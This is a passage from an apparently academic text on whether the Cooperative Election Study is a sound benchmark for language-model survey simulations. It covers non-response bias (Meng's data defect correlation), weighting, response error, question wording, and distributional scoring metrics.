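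The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any sample, however the pollster recruited it. But it assumes that people answer truthfully, since careless or mistaken answers are a separate source of error.

Meng also gives a version for weighted surveys, in which *ρ* is the correlation between the answer and a person's weight, with everyone outside the survey given a weight of zero. The second factor becomes √((1 − *f* + CV²)/*f*), where CV is the standard deviation of the respondents' weights divided by their mean, so uneven weights make this factor larger. With weights as uneven as those in the YouGov poll of 1,177 citizens, it grows by about 19 percent, so the weights have to reduce the correlation by at least 16 percent before they improve the estimate.

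### What 2.3 million answers were worth in 2016

Pollsters can't calculate *ρ* from the survey alone, because everyone in the survey has *r* = 1. After an election, they can work backwards from the error. Meng did this for the 2016 CES by comparing the candidate preferences of 35,829 respondents, all confirmed as voters by voter files, with the official result in each state. He left out the weights to measure the defect in the sample itself. The correlation averaged close to zero for Clinton and about −0.005 for Trump, meaning that Trump's voters were less likely than others to be in the survey.

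In a random sample of the 2016 electorate, the correlation would typically be about 0.00008, positive or negative. The correlation for Trump is about 60 times as large.

To show what such a correlation does, Meng imagined combining all the polls from the last weeks of the campaign. His rough guess was that they covered 1 percent of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. With *f* = 0.01 and *ρ* = −0.005, the error in an evenly divided race is

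−0.005 × √99 × 0.5 = −0.025,

or 2.5 points too low for Trump. It takes only a small difference in participation to produce this: 0.95 percent of Trump's supporters answering a poll against 1.05 percent of everyone else. A simple random sample of 400 people has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the 2.3 million answers are worth about as much as 400 random ones. In general,

*n*_eff = *f* ÷ ((1 − *f*) *ρ*²).

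Meng's effective sample size accounts for the whole error, including bias, while Kish's, in the previous section, accounts only for the precision lost through unequal weights. A pollster who treated the 2.3 million as a random sample would report a margin of error below a tenth of a point, when the correct margin is about 5 points.

The figure of 400 is illustrative and doesn't describe any published newspaper poll. Pollsters weight their samples, which can reduce the correlation *ρ*, and a modest reduction helps a great deal because the formula squares *ρ*. Cutting *ρ* from 0.005 to 0.001 would raise the effective sample size from about 400 to about 10,000.

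If the same correlation holds everywhere, the error divided by the standard error of a random sample equals *ρ* × √(*N* − 1), so it grows with the number of voters. Meng calculated that the 2016 correlation could put an estimate about 18 standard errors from the truth in California, but only about 6 in Oklahoma, which has a tenth as many voters. The state results fit this pattern. The usual 95 percent confidence interval contained Trump's actual share only in the District of Columbia, Hawaii and Vermont, which all have few voters. For Clinton, it contained the actual share in 26 of 51 places, still far below 95 percent.

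Meng tested the pattern by plotting the logarithm of this standardized error against the logarithm of each state's number of voters. The slope should be 0.5 if the correlation is constant and zero if the sample has no selection bias. He estimated slopes of 0.44 for Trump (standard error 0.09) and 0.15 for Clinton (standard error 0.16).

### The same analysis for 2024

In *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, Jay Chooi repeated the analysis on the final 2024 CES file, again without the weights. The figures come from different groups of respondents, which is easy to miss when comparing them.

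| Figure | What it measures | Respondents | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris ahead by 4 points | National vote | Likely voters, October 2024 release | Demographics, 2020 vote, likelihood of voting |
| −0.0045 | Average state correlation, Trump | Confirmed voters, 2016 | None |
| −0.0030 | Average state correlation, Trump | Likely or confirmed voters, 2024 | None |
| +0.0013 | Average state correlation, Harris | Likely or confirmed voters, 2024 | None |
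| −0.0044 | Average state correlation, Trump | Everyone asked for a preference, 2024 | None |
| 12 to 27 | Effective sample size per state, Trump | Everyone asked for a preference, 2024 | None |

The two elections can be compared using confirmed voters, for whom the correlation was −0.0045 in 2016 (Meng rounds this to −0.005) and −0.0030 in 2024. It shrank by a third but did not disappear, even though YouGov matched the sample to census records in both years. In 2024, Harris's supporters were also slightly too likely to be in the survey.

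For estimating Trump's share, the 4,222 respondents in Texas were equivalent to a random sample of 19, and the 4,035 in California to a random sample of 13, reductions of more than 99 percent. Wyoming's 88 respondents were equivalent to a random sample of 17. These effective sample sizes are similar because they depend on the correlation and on the fraction of the population surveyed, and neither varies much from state to state. To reach an effective sample size of 1,000 in Pennsylvania by adding respondents, the CES would need about 130,000 Pennsylvanians, more than twice its entire national sample.

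These effective sizes probably exaggerate the selection bias. Chooi calculated them from everyone who was asked for a preference, and 13.2 percent of them named another candidate, said they wouldn't vote or weren't sure. Candidates other than Trump and Harris got less than 2 percent of the official count. If the remaining 86.8 percent had split between the two exactly as the electorate did, Trump's share of all respondents would have been about 44 percent, nearly 6 points below his official share, even without any selection bias. Using −0.0030 instead of −0.0044 at the same sampling fraction would roughly double the effective sizes, but they would still be tiny.

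Chooi checked whether hidden Trump supporters among the undecided could explain the gap. Of the 50,396 respondents asked for a preference, 2,999 weren't sure. Counting all of them for Trump still left his share too low across the states. The evidence that the correlation is constant is weaker. The slope for Trump was close to 0.5 among all respondents and among likely voters, but not among confirmed voters, who are the best match for the official count.

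Trump's raw share among everyone asked was off by about 13 points in a typical state (root-mean-square error). The CES's post-election weights reduced this to 9 points, and respondents who chose neither candidate probably explain much of the remaining error. Chooi then tried a correction that needs no 2024 results, subtracting from each state's raw figure the error that the 2016 correlation would predict. This reduced the error to 5 points. The correction works because much the same bias appeared in both elections and the official 2016 count made it possible to measure that bias.

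The weighted October estimate missed Trump's share by 2.8 points, which is roughly the standard error of a random sample of about 320 people. One election can't give a reliable figure, and the likely-voter model and late changes of mind may have added to the miss. But 320 is far above the effective sizes for the unweighted state samples and very far below 48,732.

### Groups within the sample

Tests of language models mostly compare predictions with survey results for groups, and a sample can match the nation overall and still misrepresent a group. Suppose half of all adults are graduates, and so are 500 of the 1,000 people in a survey. A representative 1,000 would include 80 federal employees, 50 of them graduates. The survey also has 80 federal employees, but only 30 are graduates. If 70 percent of the graduates among federal employees vote Democratic and 40 percent of the others do, the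 group's true Democratic share is 59 percent, but the survey gives 51. Weighting to the national share of graduates doesn't fix this, because the survey already matches it.

Soler, of the CES team, found shifts of this size in the real data when she reweighted her five groups. Weighting federal employees to targets for gender, education, race, age, and whether they lived around Washington raised their Democratic share from 48 to 57 percent. Among military personnel, the conservative share rose 10 points, the liberal share fell 5, and the Democratic vote share fell 3. The other three groups changed much less. Blood donors went from 49 to 48 percent Democratic, crime victims went from 40 to 42, and college students became about 2 points more conservative.

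Soler started from the CES's own weights, which already adjust for past vote, so the large shifts came on top of that adjustment. These shifts show how sensitive the figures are to a group's makeup. There is no official count of how federal employees voted, so it isn't certain that 57 percent is closer to the truth than 48. The reweighting also doesn't establish whether federal employees with degrees who joined YouGov's panel vote like those who didn't join.

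Soler's remedy requires outside figures, and no comparable ones exist for ideology. The American Community Survey has no question on whether people are liberal or conservative, and no agency keeps a register of people's ideology. A researcher could take targets from another opinion survey, but would inherit that survey's selection bias.

Weighting to past vote also helps less within an ideological cell than it does nationally. Nearly all very liberal voters choose the Democrat, so the adjustment multiplies almost all their weights by the same number. That number cancels out of a reference share because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The adjustment can therefore correct how many very liberal voters are in the national sample, but it hardly changes the percentage of them who support a policy. If the very liberal people on YouGov's panel follow politics more closely than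 other very liberal people, and have more uniform opinions as a result, the reference distribution for that cell will be too lopsided, and weighting to past vote won't fix it.

Each of the twenty cells that Gong and colleagues used covers one gender and one racial category, so adjustments for gender and race also cancel out within a cell. Only adjustments for other traits, such as age and education, can change a cell's results.

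### From votes to issues

There is no official count of public opinion on issues. Ballot measures come closest, and AP VoteCast covered 11 of them in 2024, but each shows only what one state's voters thought of one legal text. The correlation for Trump's vote also may not hold for a question about abortion or health care. Meng stresses that the same data can be very good for answering one question and useless for another.

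There is nonetheless a good argument that the bias on most issues is smaller than the raw vote figures suggest. Suppose that being in the survey depends on how a person votes and nothing else related to the issue. The data defect correlation for the issue then equals the data defect correlation for the vote multiplied by the correlation between vote and issue. If that second correlation is 0.6, and both vote and issue split about evenly, a 10-point error on the vote comes with a 6-point error on the issue, and weighting to the vote removes both errors. AP VoteCast relies on a similar adjustment for its nonprobability sample of volunteers, and AP-NORC's *AP VoteCast* (2025) says the adjusted sample gives approximately unbiased estimates.

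The argument fails to the extent that people who take surveys differ from other people who voted the same way. For each group of voters *v*, let *p*ᵥ be its share of the survey and *P*ᵥ its share of the electorate. Let *a*ᵥ be support for a policy among the group's members in the survey and *A*ᵥ support among all its members. The survey's error is

Σᵥ (*p*ᵥ − *P*ᵥ) *a*ᵥ + Σᵥ *P*ᵥ (*a*ᵥ − *A*ᵥ).

Weighting the survey to match the vote makes the first sum zero and leaves the second unchanged. An invented example, which ignores third parties, shows how the weighted survey can still differ from the public.

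| | Harris's share of the vote | Support among Harris voters | Support among Trump voters | Overall support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electorate | 49% | 80% | 30% | 54.5% |
| Survey, unweighted | 58% | 85% | 25% | 59.8% |
| Survey, weighted to the vote | 49% | 85% | 25% | 54.4% |

The weighted national figure is almost exactly right, but the figures for both groups of voters are 5 points off, in opposite directions, because the survey's respondents are more partisan than other voters. A model that predicted the true figure for each group would be scored as 5 points wrong on both. If instead the survey's respondents in both groups supported the policy 5 points more than other voters did, the national figure would also be 5 points off. That could happen on a question about regulating social media, for example, if people who take online surveys have different views from people who rarely go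 online.

The October release missed the 2024 vote even after weighting to the 2020 vote, which suggests that such differences within groups of voters are real. The Pew Research Center found similar evidence in tests of other opt-in samples, where weighting on political variables reduced the average error but left a considerable part of it.

A poll's results also depend on choices the pollster has to make without knowing the right answer. Chooi cites a 2016 experiment in which *The New York Times* gave four pollsters the same raw data and got four different results. When the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski, whom Chooi also cites, allowed for uncertainty about how the people who didn't respond would have answered, one poll's error rose from a reported 3 points or so to about 49. A range that wide is useless in practice, and nobody thinks the CES is off by that much, but the increase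 shows how much of a poll's stated precision comes from assumptions about people who never answered.

A random sample wouldn't remove those assumptions. According to AP-NORC, only 2.4 percent of the people AP VoteCast selected at random took part, so they too are a small group of willing respondents. The CES may therefore be about as good a reference as researchers can get for the price and still be several points off on some questions.

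Non-voters pose a problem because model tests usually ask about all adults. Past vote shows which party a voter leans toward, but it doesn't show a non-voter's leaning. Soler and Schaffner report that non-voters with a preference favored Trump by 52 to 48 percent in 2024, the first time since 2008 that they favored the Republican in the CES. Election results can't confirm this finding. The group is also imprecisely defined. Schaffner and Kuriwaki explain that researchers commonly count anyone without a confirmed vote as a non-voter, which includes some voters whose details were too incomplete to match to voter records.

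An error of about 3 points in the CES, similar to the October miss on each candidate, could reverse the ranking of two good models. If the CES puts support for a policy at 54 percent when the true figure is 51, a model that predicts 55 percent scores better than one that predicts 51.

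## What the issue questions measure

Even a perfect sample would leave some error in the reference distribution, because the CES records the option people click, which can differ from their opinion. Most of the issue questions offer two options, support and oppose. *Whom to Query for What* (2026), a paper on choosing which people to ask which questions, used 30 of these from the 2024 survey alone. Other questions have four or five ordered options.

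| Subject | Wording | Options | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | "Make abortion illegal in all circumstances" | Support, oppose | 2016–2020 |
| Guns | "Ban assault rifles" | Support, oppose | 2016–2020 |
| Immigration | Grant legal status to illegal immigrants with no felony convictions who have worked and "paid taxes for at least 3 years" | Select or leave blank | 2012–2016 |
| Health care | "allow states to import prescription drugs from other countries" | Support, oppose | 2022 |
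| State spending | Welfare, health care, education, law enforcement and transportation, each rated separately | Five, from "greatly increase" to "greatly decrease" | 2024 |
| Trust in the federal government | How much trust the respondent has in its handling of the nation's problems | Four, from "a great deal" to "none at all" | 2024 |

Some proposals combine two ideas. A 2022 item calls for increasing both fossil fuel production and natural gas exports, so someone who supports more production but opposes more exports has no good answer. The immigration item is in a list where respondents select all the statements that apply, so those who leave it blank may oppose it, have no view, or have stopped reading.

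### People with no view

The support-or-oppose items have no "don't know" option. Someone who has never thought about importing prescription drugs can guess, go along with their party, or skip the item. Researchers usually exclude missing answers from their analysis. *Whom to Query for What* kept only respondents with complete answers and demographic traits, which left 3,326 people from a survey of 60,000.

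Other surveys make it easier to give no opinion. In the 2024 American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, interviewers could accept "don't know" for most questions. YouGov offered "not sure" in its May 2024 poll, and 9 to 12 percent of people chose it on five policies with clear majority support. Seventy-nine percent supported legal abortion when pregnancy endangers the woman's health, 11 percent opposed it and 10 percent weren't sure.

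Without the "not sure" option, support would depend on what the 10 percent who chose it did instead. If they split evenly, support would be 84 percent. If they all skipped the question, it would be 79 out of 90, or 88 percent. A model that had learned the 79 percent figure from published polls could therefore be 5 to 9 points off on a forced-choice version of the question without being wrong about anyone's opinion.

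Forced guesses also affect comparisons between groups. Coin-flip guesses move a group's result toward 50 percent, so a group with little interest in politics looks more divided than its members with real opinions are. Guesses based on party push the results for Democrats and Republicans further apart. Researchers can't tell from the survey which kind of guess a person made.

Some CES questions offer "not sure" as an answer. Sanders and colleagues removed those answers before comparing the survey with GPT-3.5, so their reference distributions cover only people who took a side. This makes the comparison fair, because GPT-3.5 also had to pick a side, but the percentages no longer describe all adults.

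Five-point agreement scales have a middle option, "neither agree nor disagree", which models predict too rarely. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict the answers of 340 people in the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey of American attitudes. When asked whether vaccines are safe, 26 percent of these people chose the middle option, but the models predicted it for only 0, 1 and 5 percent. Part of the gap comes from predicting each person's most likely answer. If everyone had a 26 percent chance of choosing the middle option, it might be nobody's most likely answer, and a model that predicts this way would never choose it. A benchmark made up of yes-or-no questions doesn't test for this problem.

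### Changes in wording and in circumstances

In 2016 and 2020, the CES asked whether people supported a proposal to "prohibit" abortions after the 20th week of pregnancy. The 2018 survey used "ban" instead. *Multivariate MRP* notes the difference but combines the three surveys anyway to get enough respondents in each state. The difference in wording probably does little harm for that purpose, but it could mislead someone testing whether a model can predict how opinion changes over time.

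Suppose that true support was 60 percent in all three surveys, and that the word "ban" sounds harsher and lowers measured support by 3 points. The surveys would show 60, 57 and 60 percent. The benchmark would mark a model that correctly predicted no change as wrong in 2018, and a reference distribution pooled from equal samples would be a point too low. Researchers can't determine the wording's real effect from the CES figures, because events in the two years between surveys could also have changed support.

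Another change altered the proposal itself. In 2016, the CES asked about requiring states to use a minimum amount of renewable energy even if electricity prices rose "somewhat". In 2020, it changed "somewhat" to "a little". Higher support in 2020 could mean that people had come to like renewable energy more, or only that the question made it sound cheaper. A fair test should give the model the wording respondents saw in the year being predicted.

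A question's meaning can also change over time even if its wording doesn't. When the CES asked about a 20-week limit in 2020, *Roe v. Wade* still protected abortion beyond that point. The Supreme Court overturned it in June 2022, and several states soon had much stricter laws, so a 20-week limit would now loosen the law there. A model trained on recent text might predict today's opinion accurately but score badly against the 2020 survey. Giving the survey date in the prompt should help, though a model may still mix opinion from the two periods.

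CES questions can become outdated before anyone answers them. Schaffner and Kuriwaki explain that the survey's directors write the common content in the summer before the election. Respondents see it in the autumn, and the 2024 data came out the following April, according to Gong and colleagues. The General Social Survey had a similar problem in 2024. Its question naming the presumptive presidential nominees was in the field when Joe Biden withdrew on July 21. NORC, the research organization that runs the survey, didn't release a corrected version until July 25, so people who answered in between saw a question that still named Biden. The public data file uses three variables to record which version each respondent saw.

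Sorting CES respondents by interview date doesn't solve the problem. Schaffner and Kuriwaki advise caution about using one year's survey to follow a campaign, because people who are easier to reach tend to answer first. A change in responses between early and late October may reflect a change in who answered.

### Careless answers

*Response error* is the difference between the answer people give and the answer that matches their view. Some of it comes from people who click without reading. If a fraction *c* of respondents choose at random between two options and true support is *t*, the survey will show

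*s* = (1 − *c*)*t* + *c*/2.

If 10 percent of respondents click at random on a support/oppose question and true support is 80 percent, measured support will be 0.9 × 80 + 5 = 77 percent, an error of 3 points. Interviewing more people wouldn't reduce the error, since the same proportion of them would click at random.

Random clicking causes larger errors for one-sided groups. When true support is 50 percent, the random clicks cancel out and the survey result is correct, but when it is 95 percent, the survey shows 90.5 percent. Very liberal and very conservative respondents therefore look less united than they are. The possible bias described in the previous section works in the opposite direction, because people who join survey panels may hold more uniform views than others with the same ideology. The two errors may partly offset each other, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel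 exactly.

Careless people don't always click at random. If the 10 percent always chose the first option and that option was "support", the survey would show 82 percent support instead of 77. On a five-point question, random clicking adds 2 points to each option, including views that almost nobody holds.

### The dispute over non-citizen voters

Careless clicks distort results most when they put people in the wrong group. The standard example is a dispute over whether non-citizens vote. In 2014 the political scientist Jesse Richman and two colleagues used CES data to argue that a small percentage do. In 2015 two of the survey's directors, Ansolabehere and Schaffner, and the YouGov researcher Luks replied in *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys* that a few citizens clicking the wrong box could account for the whole result.

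Their example has 20,000 respondents: 19,500 citizens and 500 non-citizens. If 0.1 percent of the citizens click the wrong box, about 19 of them end up among the non-citizens and make up 3.7 percent of that group. If 70 percent of citizens vote, 13 of the 19 will look like non-citizen voters. The survey would then put turnout among non-citizens at 2.5 percent even if none of them had voted. (The paper prints 2.8 percent, but 13 out of 519 is 2.5.)

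To show that such mistakes happen, Ansolabehere and colleagues used a CES panel study that re-interviewed 19,000 of the 2010 respondents in 2012 and 9,500 of those again in 2014. Of those who said they were citizens in 2010, 99.9 percent said so again in 2012, but 20 said they were non-citizens. Since Americans rarely lose their citizenship, most of the 20 had probably made a mistake in one of the two years. Voter files showed that 3 of them had voted in 2010. Another 85 respondents said both times that they were non-citizens, and none of them had voted in 2010. Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that the likely share of non-citizens who vote is zero.

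Richman, Earnest and Chattha (2017), in *A Valid Analysis of a Small Subsample*, answered that 85 people are too few to support that conclusion. In the full 2010 survey, about 1.3 percent of self-described non-citizens had a recorded vote. If that were the true rate, the chance of finding no voters among 85 people would be

(1 − 0.0132)⁸⁵ ≈ 0.32,

or about one in three. This objection is correct. By a common rule of thumb, finding none in a sample of *n* is compatible with a true rate of up to 3/*n*, which here is 3.5 percent.

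Richman and colleagues also found a problem with the explanation. If nearly everyone who changed their answer about citizenship was really a citizen, about 68 percent of them should have voted, but only 7.1 percent had. The apparent non-citizen voters also didn't share the opinions of citizens. In the 2012 survey, 57 percent of citizens wanted more border patrols, compared with 32 percent of non-citizens who hadn't voted and 22 percent of the 32 non-citizens with a recorded vote.

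These figures are evidence that many of the 32 were immigrants who hadn't become citizens, but they don't prove that the 32 voted. A respondent can also be matched to the wrong person's voter record. Schaffner and Kuriwaki acknowledge that some false matches remain, and Ansolabehere and colleagues suspected one in the panel, where a woman with a recorded vote in 2012 had said in both interviews that she wasn't registered. A non-citizen wrongly matched to a voter's record would appear to have voted while still giving a non-citizen's opinions. With so few people and two possible sources of error, the survey can't establish how many non-citizens vote.

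Both sides accept that small errors in a large group can distort the results for a small one. This also applies to the cells in model tests. Suppose a cell has 100 true members, 20 percent of whom support a policy, and the survey has 10,000 other respondents, 80 percent of whom support it. If 0.1 percent of the others click the wrong box on the question that defines the cell, the cell gains 10 people, 8 of them supporters, and its measured support rises from 20 to 25 percent. If 0.5 percent click the wrong box, it rises to 40 percent. The 121 Black Republicans in the 2021 survey form a cell of about this size, so a model that described them perfectly could still get a poor score.

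### How often people repeat an answer

Citizenship is a simple fact that rarely changes, so a repeat rate of 99.9 percent is close to the best a survey can get. People are less consistent about policy, and a different answer two years later may be a change of mind or a careless click. Two interviews can't tell these apart, but a panel with three, like the one the CES ran from 2010 to 2014, can. Let *r*₁₂ be the correlation between people's answers in the first and second interviews, and define *r*₂₃ and *r*₁₃ in the same way. Random error lowers all three correlations by the same factor, called the question's *reliability*. Real change builds up over time, so it lowers *r*₁₃ more than the other two. This gives

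reliability = *r*₁₂ × *r*₂₃ ÷ *r*₁₃.

If the correlations were 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, for example, the reliability would be 0.72. People's real opinions would correlate at 0.6 ÷ 0.72 = 0.83 from one interview to the next, and the rest of the inconsistency would be error. The method assumes that errors in different years are unrelated, that the question is equally reliable each time, and that people's later changes of mind don't depend on their earlier ones.

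A shorter gap between surveys leaves less time for real change in opinion. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave a language model the transcripts so that it could answer as each person. The participants answered 177 General Social Survey questions twice, two weeks apart, and gave the same answer 81.25 percent of the time. The model matched their first answers 68.85 percent of the time.

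Park and colleagues divided the model's accuracy by each person's own repeat rate and called the result *normalized accuracy*. It averaged 0.85 (68.85 ÷ 81.25). They reasoned that a model shouldn't be expected to predict people's answers better than the people themselves can repeat them. Without an adjustment like this, a model would lose points for failing to predict answers that were partly accidental.

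Picking options at random would match 27 percent of the answers, for a normalized accuracy of 0.33, so the baseline for the model's 0.85 is 0.33, not zero. The model covered (68.85 − 27.03) ÷ (81.25 − 27.03), or 77 percent, of the distance between random guessing and the participants' own consistency.

The repeat rate isn't a strict upper limit on a model's accuracy either, because a model can in principle predict a person's answers more reliably than the person repeats them. Suppose a person leans toward supporting a policy and says so 90 percent of the time, with each answer independent of the last. Two of their answers will agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, but a model that always predicts "support" will be right 90 percent of the time. People may also remember what they said two weeks earlier, which would raise the repeat rate without making their opinions firmer. The repeat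 rate is still a sensible yardstick, because a model that falls well short of it has missed something stable about the person.

Questions that people answer inconsistently also tend to be harder for models. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) compares human consistency with model accuracy on 68 questions, many of them from experiments on decision-making rather than politics. People's answers matched their own earlier ones with an average accuracy of 0.82, and the model's average accuracy was 0.76. The rank correlation between the two measures across questions was 0.64. The paper suggests that ambiguous questions are difficult for both people and models.

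Changes in individual answers matter much less for predictions about groups, because they can cancel out. Suppose 600 out of 1,000 people support a policy, and by the next interview 100 supporters and 100 opponents have switched sides. People's first answers predict their second ones only 80 percent of the time, but support is still 60 percent, so a model that predicted 60 percent would be exactly right in both interviews. If a fifth of people switch at random, with either direction equally likely, the percentage typically moves by about 0.8 points for a cell of 3,000 people and about 4 points for a cell of 121.

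A stable percentage can still be inaccurate. In the earlier example with 10 percent random clicking, the survey would show about 77 percent support in both interviews, while true support was 80 percent.

A model can also predict individuals well and their group badly. If 80 percent of a group support a policy, a model that predicts "support" for every member will be correct for 80 percent of them but will overestimate the group's support by 20 points. Huang and Lee found that writing the prompt as a formal survey record, instead of addressing the model casually as the respondent, made Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety agree more closely with those of individual people. The same change moved the model's predicted response distribution further from the real one.

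## How a predicted distribution is scored

To score a model against the CES, a researcher chooses the questions, drops respondents who don't fit the categories, sorts the rest into cells, computes a reference distribution for each cell, gets the model's predicted distribution, and measures the gap between the two distributions. The choices at each step can change a score by several points even if the model's predictions stay the same.

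### From the survey file to the cells

Gong and colleagues picked their 84 questions by hand. They left out questions about factual knowledge (such as who was running for an office), personal experience (such as whether the respondent had ever run for one) and political leaning. Ideology is one of the traits that define the cells, so telling a model that a group is very liberal would give it the answer to a question about political leaning. The questions they kept had two, four or five options.

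They then dropped everyone they couldn't place in one of the twenty cells, mostly people who had skipped a question about themselves. Because the cells had only two genders, they also dropped non-binary respondents, 0.73 percent of the sample. Excluding the people who skipped questions may be a larger problem, because those who won't choose an ideology may also care less about politics than other respondents. With 84 questions and 20 cells, this left 1,680 reference distributions to predict.

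Broad cells contain more people but hide differences among them. "Non-white" combines Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans, among others, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that it is crude. Narrow cells can have too few respondents. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models on the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, points out that 15 respondents give a less stable reference than 350. Using as many human responses as possible partly addresses this. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) queries models about a small sample of people but always computes the human distributions from the full dataset.

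The prediction and the reference must also cover the same mix of people. When Sanders and colleagues compared whole distributions for men and for women, they did not match the two sides on ideology or race. GPT-3.5 had answered as each of the five ideological groups equally often, but the CES respondents were not evenly divided among them. Suppose support for a policy falls from 90 percent among the very liberal to 70, 50, 30 and 10 percent in the other groups. If the groups are equal in size, overall support is 50 percent. If they are instead 10, 15, 30, 25 and 20 percent of the sample, overall support is 44 percent, so a model that predicted every group perfectly but counted the groups equally would be 6 points off.

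Averaging the scores also requires a choice of weights. A plain average over 1,680 distributions gives a small cell the same weight as a large one, and it gives a topic with eight questions eight times the weight of a topic with one. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) averages within each topic first and then across topics. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* weights its 133 items from the 2024 CES because they belong to 40 parent questions with different numbers of parts.

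### From replies to a predicted distribution

With direct distribution prompting, the model's reply is already a distribution. Gong and colleagues' prompt labeled only the two ends of the scale. On a question with four levels of approval, the model therefore had to infer what the second and third levels meant, while respondents could read all four labels.

With single-individual prompting, the researcher has to count replies to get a distribution. Gong and colleagues collected twenty per cell, so each reply was worth 5 percentage points. If a model would choose "support" half the time, the share in twenty independent replies has a standard error of 11 points. The prediction would then miss the model's own long-run share by about 9 points on average, and this noise would count as prediction error. More replies would reduce it, but they would not help a model that gives the same answer every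 time, because its replies have no noise to reduce.

When the model answers as particular people, researchers can combine its answers in two ways. Suppose it answers ten times for each of 1,000 people and chooses "support" six times for each person. A researcher who keeps each person's most common answer gets 100 percent support, but one who averages the frequencies gets 60 percent. Huang and Lee used the most common answer as their main prediction because they wanted to compare it with each person's real answer. They also averaged the frequencies to check their distributional results.

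### Mean, spread and distance

Number a question's options from 1 to *K*. Let *p*ₖ be the share of the cell that chose option *k* in the survey and *q*ₖ the share that the model predicted. The survey's average answer is *μ*ₚ = Σ *k p*ₖ, and its standard deviation is *σ*ₚ = √(Σ (*k* − *μ*ₚ)² *p*ₖ). Define *μ*_q and *σ*_q in the same way for the prediction. Gong and colleagues score the prediction with three measures.

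The *mean difference* is |*μ*_q − *μ*ₚ|, the gap between the two average answers.

The *standard deviation difference* is *σ*_q − *σ*ₚ. It is negative when the model predicts that a group is more united than it is, and positive when the model predicts that the group is more divided than it is.

The *earth mover's distance*, also called the Wasserstein distance, is the least amount of probability, times the distance moved, needed to turn one distribution into the other. For ordered options there is a simple formula. Let *F*ₚ(*k*) be the share of the survey at option *k* or below, and *F*_q(*k*) the same for the prediction. Then

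distance = Σ |*F*ₚ(*k*) − *F*_q(*k*)|, summed from *k* = 1 to *K* − 1.

The formula works because each term is the net probability that has to cross the boundary between option *k* and the next one. Here is an invented five-option question.

| Option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey share | 10% | 20% | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| Predicted share | 5% | 15% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Survey, this option or below | 10% | 30% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
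| Prediction, this option or below | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Gap | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 20 points, so the distance is 0.20 answer steps. The average answer is 3.35 in the survey and 3.45 in the prediction, a mean difference of 0.10 steps. The standard deviations are 1.31 and 1.12, a difference of about −0.20 steps. This model predicts the average closely but puts too many people near the middle.

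Results measured in answer steps are hard to compare between questions with different numbers of options, so researchers usually rescale the options to run from 0 to 1. This divides each result by *K* − 1, the number of steps from the first option to the last. In the example, *K* − 1 is 4, so the distance becomes 0.05, the mean difference 0.025 and the standard deviation difference about −0.05.

Another common measure, *total variation distance*, ignores the order of the options. It is half the sum of |*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ|, or 0.15 in the example. Suppose a prediction matches the survey except that it moves the 10 percent of respondents at option 1 to another option. Total variation is 0.10 whether they move to option 2 or option 5, while the earth mover's distance is 0.10 steps for option 2 and 0.40 steps for option 5. Confusing "strongly oppose" with "oppose" is a smaller mistake than confusing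 it with "strongly support", so the earth mover's distance suits scales like these better. Total variation suits options with no natural order, such as a list of candidates. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) chooses between the two measures for its surveys on this basis, and *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) reports both.

For a yes-or-no question, the mean difference, the earth mover's distance and the total variation are all equal. If 70 percent of a cell support a policy and the model predicts 60, each is 0.10. The standard deviation difference adds no information, since the standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer depends only on the share who say yes. It can also mislead, because it is zero when a model predicts 30 percent support and the survey shows 70, even though the model has the majority wrong.

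### What the distance implies about the other measures

On a common scale, the earth mover's distance is never smaller than the mean difference. To see why, write the average answer in terms of the cumulative shares. Everyone scores at least 1, everyone above option 1 scores at least one more, and so on, which gives

*μ*ₚ = *K* − Σ *F*ₚ(*k*), summed from *k* = 1 to *K* − 1.

For the survey in the example, this is 5 − (0.10 + 0.30 + 0.50 + 0.75) = 3.35, as before. Subtracting the same expression for the prediction,

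|*μ*_q − *μ*ₚ| = |Σ (*F*ₚ(*k*) − *F*_q(*k*))| ≤ Σ |*F*ₚ(*k*) − *F*_q(*k*)| = distance.

The inequality holds because positive and negative gaps can cancel in the first sum but not in the second. In the example, 15 points of movement are up the scale and 5 are down, so the mean changes by 10 points and the distance is 20. The two measures are equal when all the movement is in the same direction.

For direct prompting, Gong and colleagues report an average mean difference of 0.147 and an average earth mover's distance of 0.090. These figures must be on different scales, because on the same scale the earth mover's distance would be at least as large as the mean difference in every cell, and so on average.

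The most likely reason is how Gong and colleagues normalized the distance. In the earlier study, Sanders and colleagues divided it by the number of options, *K*, instead of by *K* − 1. On a yes-or-no question this halves the distance, so a 20-point miss has a mean difference of 0.20 and a distance of 0.10. If Gong and colleagues did the same, most of the discrepancy would disappear, but not all of it, because dividing by *K* can't bring the distance below half the mean difference. The largest mean difference they report is 0.846, which would require a distance of at least 0.423 in that cell, but their largest distance is 0.396.

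The reported standard deviation difference seems to use yet another scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, a standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, so two standard deviations can't differ by more than 0.5, but the largest reported difference is 0.591. That figure is probably in answer steps.

The figures 0.090 and 0.147 therefore do not show that the model predicts whole distributions better than averages, and 0.090 does not mean an error of 9 percentage points. Comparing two methods on the same measure is safer because both go through the same conversion. Even then, dividing by *K* makes yes-or-no questions look easier than they are, because the worst possible score is 0.5 with two options and 0.8 with five.

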